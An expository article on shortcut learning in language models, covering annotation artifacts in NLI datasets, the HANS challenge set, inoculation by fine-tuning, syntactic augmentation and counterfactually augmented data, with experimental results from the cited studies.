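# Counterfactual data augmentation and debiasing against known shortcuts in language models

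## Shortcuts and how training data teaches them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but fails when the data change. Debiasing against known shortcuts is a family of machine-learning techniques that aim to stop a model from relying on a shortcut that somebody has already identified. One of these techniques, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of training examples with small edits that change the correct answer. Others filter the training set, alter the training objective or correct the score that a model learns to maximise. In this literature, "bias" usually means a shortcut in a dataset or a model, not social prejudice.

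Most of the early experiments used one task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the relationship between them. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so its label is neutral.

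The dog example comes from the instructions for SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs built on photo captions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed with MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents. Developers usually use either dataset for fine-tuning. They take a language model such as Google's BERT, which has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text, and train it further on the labelled pairs.

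An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it measures in-distribution performance, which is performance on new examples with the same statistics. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from another source, or examples in which the correlations in the training data no longer hold. A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test that targets a particular shortcut, using examples on which a model that relies on that shortcut must fail.

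### Shortcuts and robust features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that pass in-distribution tests but fail out-of-distribution ones. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape and position predicted the label equally well, so the training pictures could not show which one mattered, and the network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed.

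A spurious correlation is the statistical pattern behind a shortcut, and a heuristic is a stated rule that uses such a correlation, such as "shared words mean entailment". Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The watery background is irrelevant when the aim is to classify birds by their bodies, but it is the relevant feature when classifying them by habitat.

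The counterpart of a shortcut is a robust feature, a feature of the text whose relation to the label stays the same when the data source changes. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small linear model to explain why training data alone cannot separate the two. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A robust feature x_r follows a normal distribution with mean yμ_r, and a spurious feature x_s follows one with mean yμ_s. The two have the same form, and the only difference is that the second distribution may change at test time. Least-squares regression on the training data gives the weights

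w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ μ, where μ = (μ_r, μ_s),

and these put weight on x_s, although a model that ignored it would be the safe one.

A simple example shows how much a shortcut can affect accuracy. Suppose a model has one robust feature and one shortcut feature, x_s, which are independent given the label, with both means and both noise variances equal to 1. Each feature then gets a weight of 1/3. On the training distribution, the robust feature alone classifies 84% of examples correctly, and the two together classify 92%. The two-feature model's accuracy falls to 76% if x_s becomes pure noise at test time, and to 50% if x_s reverses its sign. The robust feature alone would still classify 84% correctly in either case, but in-distribution tests favour the two-feature model.

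### Cues from the writing of the datasets

The shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI come largely from how people wrote the examples. For SNLI, about 2,500 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw photo captions without the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. People who do this all day find quick methods, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call the traces of those methods annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. One worker who saw the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" used negation to write a false sentence, saying that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks". Negation words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction this way. Added purposes ("to help provide for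 her family") became signs of a neutral label, and vague general nouns became signs of entailment. The instructions probably contributed, since their sample answer about dogs included "animals" and "outdoors", which both turned up among the typical words of entailed sentences.

Training a classifier on the hypothesis alone shows how much these traces reveal about the label. Because the label describes a relation between two sentences, such a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan and colleagues trained one on single words and word pairs from the hypothesis, and it reached 67% accuracy on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural version on ten datasets. It beat the most-common-label guess on six of them,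 with 69% against 34% on SNLI. In their word counts, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction, and 88% of the uses of "sleeping" were also in contradictions, because saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any caption about an activity.

The cue persists in new genres, where the premises differ but the writing task is much the same. On MNLI's "mismatched" test set, which covers five genres absent from the training data, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3%, against 53.9% on the familiar genres.

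Replacing the workers with language models strengthened the shortcuts in one comparison (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*). The researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the SNLI instructions. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, against 72% on the human-written one. GPT-4's most common contradiction was that somebody was "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated.

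A cue in the data doesn't prove that a full model, given both sentences, uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the first part of SNLI and 72.7% on the second. This gap suggests that the model uses such cues, but the second part may also contain pairs that are difficult for other reasons. A cleaner test needs examples built so that a specific heuristic gives the wrong answer.

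### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test for words shared by the two sentences, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Workers often wrote entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. HANS covers three heuristics that a model could learn from this pattern.

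- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

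Each shortcut after the first is a special case of the one above it. Counts by McCoy and colleagues show that all three usually predict the correct label in MNLI's training data. The last two columns give BERT's accuracy on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Heuristic | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it | BERT, heuristic right | BERT, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
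| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98% | 16% |

HANS is generated from templates. For example, the template "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]", paired with the hypothesis "The [second noun] [verb]", yields the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". Each of the three heuristics has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, and each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. The vocabulary lets every noun plausibly do what the verbs describe, so a model cannot succeed by detecting implausible events, such as a book reading a student. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences. A model that always follows the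 heuristics scores 100% on the half of HANS where they give the right answer and 0% on the other half.

The four models in the 2019 experiment came close to that. They were BERT, a bag-of-words model, a model that read sentences in order and a model that worked from parse trees. They scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI. On the half of HANS where the heuristics mislead, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while random guessing would give 50%. Difficulty does not explain the low scores, because three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with nearly the same accuracy on both labels, whereas the models' errors were almost all in one direction.

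BERT also seems to have learned the relevant grammar. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"), but earlier work had found it good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the problem was largely the training set, which held too little evidence of how word order affects the label. Their conclusion is supported by the fact that retraining on HANS-like examples brought BERT close to a perfect score on HANS.

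These figures come from older models and don't measure current systems. However, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models still rely on spurious correlations between sentence structure and subject area.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads. The training data was compatible with more than one rule, and which one a copy learned depended on these random differences. A 20-point gain on HANS from a single run of a debiasing method may therefore be due to chance.

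### Why training keeps a cue that is usually right

Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs (0.07%) contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Counterexamples to the negation cue are also rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes an MNLI training split in which 1,521 of 206,175 examples are entailments with a negation word.

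The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is a second reason. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label, and its gradient with respect to that label's score has magnitude 1 − p. Once a cue has brought p close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, so the model learns little else from the example. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with a small network and points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made one coordinate sufficient to separate the two classes, the network stopped using the other coordinate.

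The same arithmetic can also favour the counterexamples. Suppose a model gives entailment a probability of 99% whenever the words overlap. The 2,158 supporting pairs then push with a combined strength of about 22, and the 261 contradicting pairs with about 258. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that capable models can get past a shortcut this way, because the rare examples dominate the gradient once the common ones contribute little to it.

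Rare training examples that contradict a shortcut may not teach a model the robust feature, because the model can memorise them instead. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studied a linear task that offered a perfectly reliable feature beside a shortcut. It found that ordinary training used the shortcut for most examples and overfitted the rest, and traced this to a built-in preference for the boundary with the widest margin. A model can also fit the contradicting examples by learning a second shortcut. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can get about half of them right with the rule "negation only in the premise means contradiction", without learning any grammar.

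More data can lead a model to replace a shortcut with a more complex rule, but only if the data include examples that the shortcut gets wrong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression: a complex rule is worth learning only when it shortens the description of the labels by more than the length of the rule itself. The saving comes from the examples that the shortcut gets wrong, and it grows as a larger dataset supplies more of them. In their experiments, networks given more data moved from simple shortcuts to complex features, as the theory predicts.

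### Where a fix can act

Someone who knows the cue can intervene at several points. They can add counterexamples to the training data, edit existing pairs until the label flips, or remove pairs that the cue makes too easy. They can also change the loss to give less credit for answers that the cue alone would have produced. For chat models, they can also intervene on the reward. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to score answers, then train the language model to score well, so a cue that the reward model relies on becomes a target for the language model. Without changing the model, one can also rewrite the input at test time or add instructions to it.

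A better score on the challenge set that inspired a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. Evaluations also need to test whether the improvement transfers to wordings, constructions or cues that the fix did not train on, since a model can learn thirty templates without learning syntax. They also need to check for substitution, in which a model relies less on one cue but more on another. Gururangan and colleagues saw that risk in the most obvious remedy in 2018. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, where it becomes a cue against contradiction.

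## Fine-tuning on a small number of counterexamples

The simplest response to a model that fails a challenge set is to train it on part of that set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a diagnostic method. They compare the challenge examples to a vaccine, since a small dose shows whether the model can adapt. (Despite its name, the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) is different: it adds a system prompt to the training data to reduce unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.)

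### How inoculation works

The method has three steps.

1. Train the model on the original dataset and test it on both the original test set and the challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on a small number of challenge examples. Liu and colleagues tried several amounts, up to 1,000, and stopped once accuracy on held-back original data had not improved for five passes.
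3. Test the model again on both sets, using challenge examples that it has not seen.

Three results are informative.

- If the gap closes and accuracy on the original test holds, the model could learn the missing pattern. The fault probably lies in the original training data, which contained too few examples of it.
- If neither score changes, the fault probably lies in the model, which can't adapt even after some exposure.
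- If accuracy on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict in some way. Their labels may occur in different proportions, or one may contain shortcuts that the other lacks.

The diagnosis needs a challenge set with reasonably balanced labels. If every example is a contradiction, the model only has to learn to answer "contradiction", so its new score reveals very little.

### Results on the stress tests

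Liu and colleagues applied the method to five "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues had built for NLI in 2018, mostly by automatically altering MNLI examples. They used two models that predate BERT: ESIM, which reads sentences in order, and decomposable attention, which ignores word order.

| Stress test | Change | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closes, original accuracy holds |
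| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap nearly closes, original accuracy holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word, such as "ordets" for "orders" | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses new pairs that contain quantities | Gap closes, original accuracy falls |

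On the word-overlap and negation tests, ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set. However, each test adds one fixed, meaningless phrase to every hypothesis, so a model can pass by learning to ignore that phrase and may still treat every other "not" as a sign of contradiction. The word-overlap test also exposes the opposite error from HANS. Its added phrase lowers the overlap between the sentences, so a model that relies on overlap misses real entailments, while on HANS such a model predicts entailments that aren't there.

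A version of ESIM that also read individual letters did no better on spelling errors, which suggests that the weakness goes beyond how the model represents words. We can learn less from the length test, because ESIM's accuracy on it was only 2.5% lower to begin with.

Numerical reasoning looked like a success at first. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and decomposable attention with 750, although nobody would expect 100 sentence pairs to teach a model arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three rules are enough to score 82% on this test:

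1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of those phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 pairs.

None of the rules compares two numbers. A model that learned similar rules would have replaced one set of shortcuts with another, which would also help explain why its accuracy on MNLI fell.

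The last test was reading comprehension. In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage. Adversarial SQuAD, which Jia and Liang built in 2017, adds a distracting sentence to the end of the passage. For example, a question about a quarterback in Super Bowl XXXIII comes with a sentence about a quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 of these examples closed about 60% of the gap between its scores on the two datasets, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence.

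Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested whether a small ELECTRA model was learning the distractor's usual position. They shuffled the sentences of each passage so that the distractor could appear anywhere, and measured F1, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Fine-tuning on 700 examples raised F1 from 71.0 to 81.3 with the distractor in its usual place, but only from 69.1 to 73.9 on the shuffled passages. The gain on the shuffled passages was less than half as large, so the model seems to have partly learned where the distractor was. Adding more examples eventually lowered the shuffled score.

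Chen and Tanrikulu got better results by choosing the 500 examples on which the model's answers had varied most during training. F1 then reached 83.4 on the usual passages, a gain of 12.4 points, and 76.0 on the shuffled ones, a gain of only 7.0 points.

### Learning a phenomenon or a dataset

A closed gap can therefore mean that the model has learned the phenomenon or only the challenge set's regularities. According to *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), the second explanation is more likely for good scores after this kind of fine-tuning. To find out which is true, the new test examples need to differ from the training examples in a controlled way.

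In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) took a BERT model already fine-tuned on MNLI and fine-tuned it further on counterexamples. One of their two datasets covered dative alternation, the relation between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Its contradictions drop the second object, so a premise about lending Italy some land is paired with a hypothesis about lending Italy itself. Before the further fine-tuning, BERT got 99.9% of the entailments right but only 2.3% of the contradictions, as expected of a model using the lexical overlap heuristic. After 4,000 training examples, its accuracy on contradictions was about 90%.

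This improvement carried over almost fully to new verbs. It carried over less well from simple sentences to long ones with deeper grammatical structure, and BERT needed complex training examples to do well on those.

The other dataset tested number comparisons, such as whether "more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years". BERT seemed to learn these too, although it needed about 10,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues then trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, far below its accuracy on the training range. They concluded that BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. A researcher using the original version of inoculation would have missed this and wrongly attributed the gap to MNLI instead of the model.

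Accuracy on the original task, MNLI, also fell by about 2% after the dative training and by up to 6.5% after the number training. Rozen and colleagues suggest training on MNLI and the counterexamples together, as was done in the HANS experiments.

### Retraining on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and retrained their four models on the mixture. The new examples used the same thirty constructions as HANS but none of its sentence pairs. BERT then scored 100%, to the nearest point, on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. Decomposable attention reached only 26% on the pairs where lexical overlap suggests the wrong label, because it does not use word order. Its MNLI accuracy also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%.

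BERT could have achieved its perfect score by memorising thirty templates. To check this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the thirty constructions out of the added data and tested the model on those six. The table shows some of the results for BERT.

| Withheld construction | Correct answer | MNLI alone | With the other HANS-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|
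| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors", "The artists saw the authors" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager", "The lawyers advised the manager" | Entailed | 100% | 96% |
| "Unless the senators ran, …", "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| "Because the banker ran, …", "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
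| "The senators were helped by the managers", "The senators helped the managers" | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists", "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

The adverbs are the clearest case of transfer. The added data contained neither type of adverb sentence, but BERT distinguished "certainly" from "probably" most of the time. It gave almost all the sentences with "because" and "unless" the same answer. It no longer treated every clause in the premise as true, but it also rejected the clauses that were true.

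The clearest evidence that BERT learned a new rule comes from passives. When McCoy and colleagues withheld entailed passives, the added data still contained passives that were not entailed. BERT's accuracy on the entailed ones fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. The reverse experiment fits this explanation. When the only passives in the added data were entailed, BERT labelled every non-entailed passive as entailed. A one-sided set of counterexamples can therefore create a new shortcut while removing an old one. This doesn't always happen. BERT scored 100% on one withheld type of entailed conjunction even though the added data contained similar pairs with the opposite label.

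McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), which do not occur in HANS. The added examples raised its accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. This may be because most HANS sentences are short.

### Syntactic augmentation

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer examples, which they made from MNLI sentences. They wanted to decide between two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS.

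- According to the Missed Connection Hypothesis, BERT already represents the relevant syntax, but MNLI has too few examples to show that syntax matters for inference. A small number of examples of one construction should then be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions.
- According to the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, BERT's representations lack some of the syntactic information. It would then need many examples of each construction, and improvements would spread little.

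Both could be true, each for different constructions.

One of their source examples has the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". *Inversion* swaps the subject and object of the hypothesis, giving "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". *Passivization* turns the original hypothesis into "16 El Grecos are contained by this small collection", which keeps its meaning. Applying both gives "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", which reverses the meaning.

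Min and colleagues paired the new sentence either with the original premise or with the original hypothesis. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples, added each set to MNLI and trained BERT several times on each mixture. Some examples were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some labels were doubtful, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer too. These flaws did no visible harm, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

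Pairing an inverted sentence with the original hypothesis worked best by far. On cases where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, this raised BERT's average accuracy from 28% to 46% with 101 examples, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. Pairing the inverted sentence with the original premise reached only 44%, even with the largest set. The first pairing probably worked better because a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and its inversion have almost exactly the same words, which makes the pair a direct counterexample to the heuristic. Shuffling the words at random and assigning random labels did not reliably improve accuracy.

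The next table gives BERT's average accuracy on parts of HANS after training with the best method.

| HANS examples | Correct answer | MNLI alone | With 405 | With 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | Not entailed | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | Not entailed | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | Not entailed | 1% | 29% | 13% |
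| Passives | Entailed | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| All lexical overlap | Entailed | 96% | 77% | 77% |
| All subsequence | Not entailed | 5% | 25% | 23% |
| All constituent | Not entailed | 13% | 23% | 18% |

Min and colleagues take the gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases as support for the Missed Connection Hypothesis, because the added examples were all simple inversions. They think the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may hold for passives. This is compatible with the earlier HANS experiment, where BERT did learn passives, but from about 1,000 direct examples of each type.

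BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 77% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the right answer, so the gains came partly from answering "entailment" less often. Over all of HANS, its accuracy rose only from 57% to 62%.

After training with 1,215 inversions, BERT did worse than guessing on passives, answering "entailment" for 67% of those that were entailed and 87% of those that were not. A simple rule would produce this pattern, namely answering "not entailment" whenever a noun has moved to the other side of the verb. Every inversion example fits that rule. So do the relative clauses, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where the banker moves from after the verb to before it. The rule gives the wrong answers on passives because an active sentence with the same meaning puts the nouns on opposite sides. It cannot be the whole explanation,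 since accuracy also rose from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where no noun moves. But it does make the improvement on relative clauses weaker evidence of syntactic knowledge.

### Variation between runs

The reliability of such gains depends on how much HANS scores vary without any intervention. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, average accuracy on cases where lexical overlap misleads was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 20 points about a quarter of the time.

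Scores on individual constructions vary even more. Across the 100 runs, accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object averaged 19% and ranged from 0% to 66%. The 0% in the original HANS paper is therefore at the bottom of the range. On pairs with prepositional phrases, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

The results of Min and colleagues hold up well against this variation. They trained 15 models with each size of their best set and compared them with the 100 earlier runs, so their 45-point gain is far too large to be chance. However, they drew each set of added examples only once, so their runs don't show how much the results depend on which sentences were in the set.

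The withheld-construction results come from far fewer training runs, but the largest changes also fall outside the range of ordinary runs. None of the 100 ordinary runs scored below 99% on entailed passives, so a fall to 0% must come from the added data. The standard deviations for the other two heuristics are also smaller, at 2 points for subsequences and 4 for constituents.

The runs seem to differ because they reached different solutions to the task. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that runs that did well on lexical overlap and runs that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of similar weight settings with low loss, and moving between basins means passing through settings with higher loss.

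Training length also affects HANS scores. Most of these experiments fine-tuned BERT for three passes through the data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which used the same setup, notes that training for more than ten passes significantly improves HANS scores in all its settings. A fair test of added counterexamples therefore needs a baseline trained for as long.

### Larger models

Later experiments on larger models have mostly tested them on HANS without adding counterexamples to the training data. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) found that the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT generalised from MNLI to HANS more consistently than the base versions. Size helped only above a certain threshold, and the models also needed longer fine-tuning.

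In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters on just 16 NLI examples, repeating this with ten different samples. They tested the models on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The smallest models did badly. With 6.7 billion parameters or more, most models trained on MNLI examples did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI, but results still varied widely between samples.

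Those good results depended on using HANS scores to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy on the original task, only the largest models generalised well. This suggests that a small set of counterexamples could also be used to select a model instead of training one. For a model with 13 billion parameters, scores on 50 random HANS examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full test. A developer who does this needs a different challenge set for the final evaluation.

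Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, got less encouraging results on the whole of HANS. They fine-tuned models on 128 NLI examples and chose checkpoints by accuracy on the original task. OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 59% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. OLMo2 with 32 billion scored 62% after training on examples from MNLI and 67% with examples from SNLI.

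They also examined whether progress on one out-of-distribution test predicts progress on another. During each fine-tuning run, they tracked scores on seven such tests and subtracted the part that accuracy on the original task could explain. The remaining scores were positively correlated for some pairs of tests and negatively for others, and the same pair could change sign from one model to another. A fix that raises HANS scores may therefore leave scores on another test unchanged, or even lower them.

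*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports the closest large-scale parallel to the withheld-construction experiment, using prompts instead of training. It tested a 530-billion-parameter model on HANS with solved examples in the prompt. When these examples could include the construction under test, accuracy rose substantially as more were added. When they came only from other constructions, adding more mostly lowered accuracy, and only the largest and longest-trained versions of the model benefited from more than the first few.

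## Counterfactually augmented data: the method and its first results

Researchers had to know which constructions the model got wrong before they could write the HANS-like counterexamples. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) comes from a more general instruction to change an existing example as little as possible so that a different label becomes correct.

### Two kinds of edit

A label-flipping edit changes the correct answer, as when replacing "gripping" with "dull" in "The film is gripping" turns a positive review negative. A label-preserving edit, such as a paraphrase or a swapped name, keeps the answer the same. Label-flipping edits teach a model which changes in the text affect the answer, while label-preserving edits teach it which changes to ignore. Both are counterfactual because they show how the text would read if one thing were different, but CAD usually refers to the label-flipping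 kind.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of test, one for each kind of edit. A sensitivity test checks that the prediction changes when an edit changes the label, and an invariance test checks that it stays the same when an edit changes only something irrelevant to the label. Developers can also use label-preserving pairs in training by adding a penalty to the loss, such as |f(x) − f(x′)|, the absolute difference between the model's predictions for the two versions.

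To make a label-preserving edit, someone must first identify an irrelevant feature, and the edit helps only with that feature, as when swapping "he" for "she" addresses gender. Someone who understands the task can make a label-flipping edit without identifying any such feature. Whatever the editor leaves unchanged then appears with both labels, including cues nobody has noticed, so a model that relies only on those cues cannot get both versions right.

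### Collecting the edits

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk to edit film reviews from the website IMDb and sentence pairs from SNLI. The workers had three instructions:

- The new label must accurately describe the edited text.
- The text must stay coherent.
- Nothing should change unnecessarily.

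For the film reviews, the researchers left out the longest 20% and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers edited each review. The researchers checked every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one revision per original. This left 2,440 pairs, split into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

The workers flipped the reviews' labels in many ways. Some replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", some put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic, and some changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either were changed by both, so each revision shows just a few of the ways the label could have been flipped.

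Each SNLI pair needed four revisions. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and in a separate task they did the same with the premise. In one original pair, labeled a contradiction, the premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" and the hypothesis is "The man has no glasses". Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the pair an entailment, and changing it to "The man wears bifocals" makes it neutral. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set had 1,666 originals and 6,664 revisions. *PairCFR*, which presents a later method that trains on originals and revisions as pairs, reports totals of 2,266 originals and 9,064 revisions, including validation and test data (*PairCFR* (2024)).

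### How a genre word loses its link to the label

Linear classifiers trained on the original film reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, although neither word expresses an opinion. An editor might change the invented negative review "This horror film is dull, and the script wastes a good cast" to "This horror film is gripping, and the script rewards a good cast." The editor would keep "horror" because removing it would be an unnecessary change.

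Suppose that 100 training reviews contain "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. If the editors always keep the word, the revisions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews. The combined set has 100 of each, so "horror" no longer predicts the label. This works for any starting split because each review contributes one example of each label. The word "dull" keeps its link to negative reviews because editors remove it when they make a review positive.

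Both versions have to be in the training set. In the revisions alone, "horror" would be a sign of a positive review.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested how well the unedited words predict a review's label. They deleted the edited passages from the original reviews and trained models on the remaining text, which would fit either label. A linear classifier still got 57.8% of ordinary test reviews right, while BERT got 49.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

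### Results on film reviews

The table gives accuracy on the original and revised test reviews for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that uses word frequencies.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
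| Both (3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The SVM trained on originals scored close to chance on revisions, and the one trained on revisions did little better on originals. Training on both fixed most of this problem, but the SVM then scored 1.4 points lower on the original test than one trained on the same number of ordinary reviews. Adding more ordinary reviews instead helped much less, and even 19,000 originals brought the SVM to only 60.9% on revisions. BERT lost only about five points on revisions when trained on originals alone, so it had much less to gain. This may be because its pretraining had included text in which these patterns do not hold.

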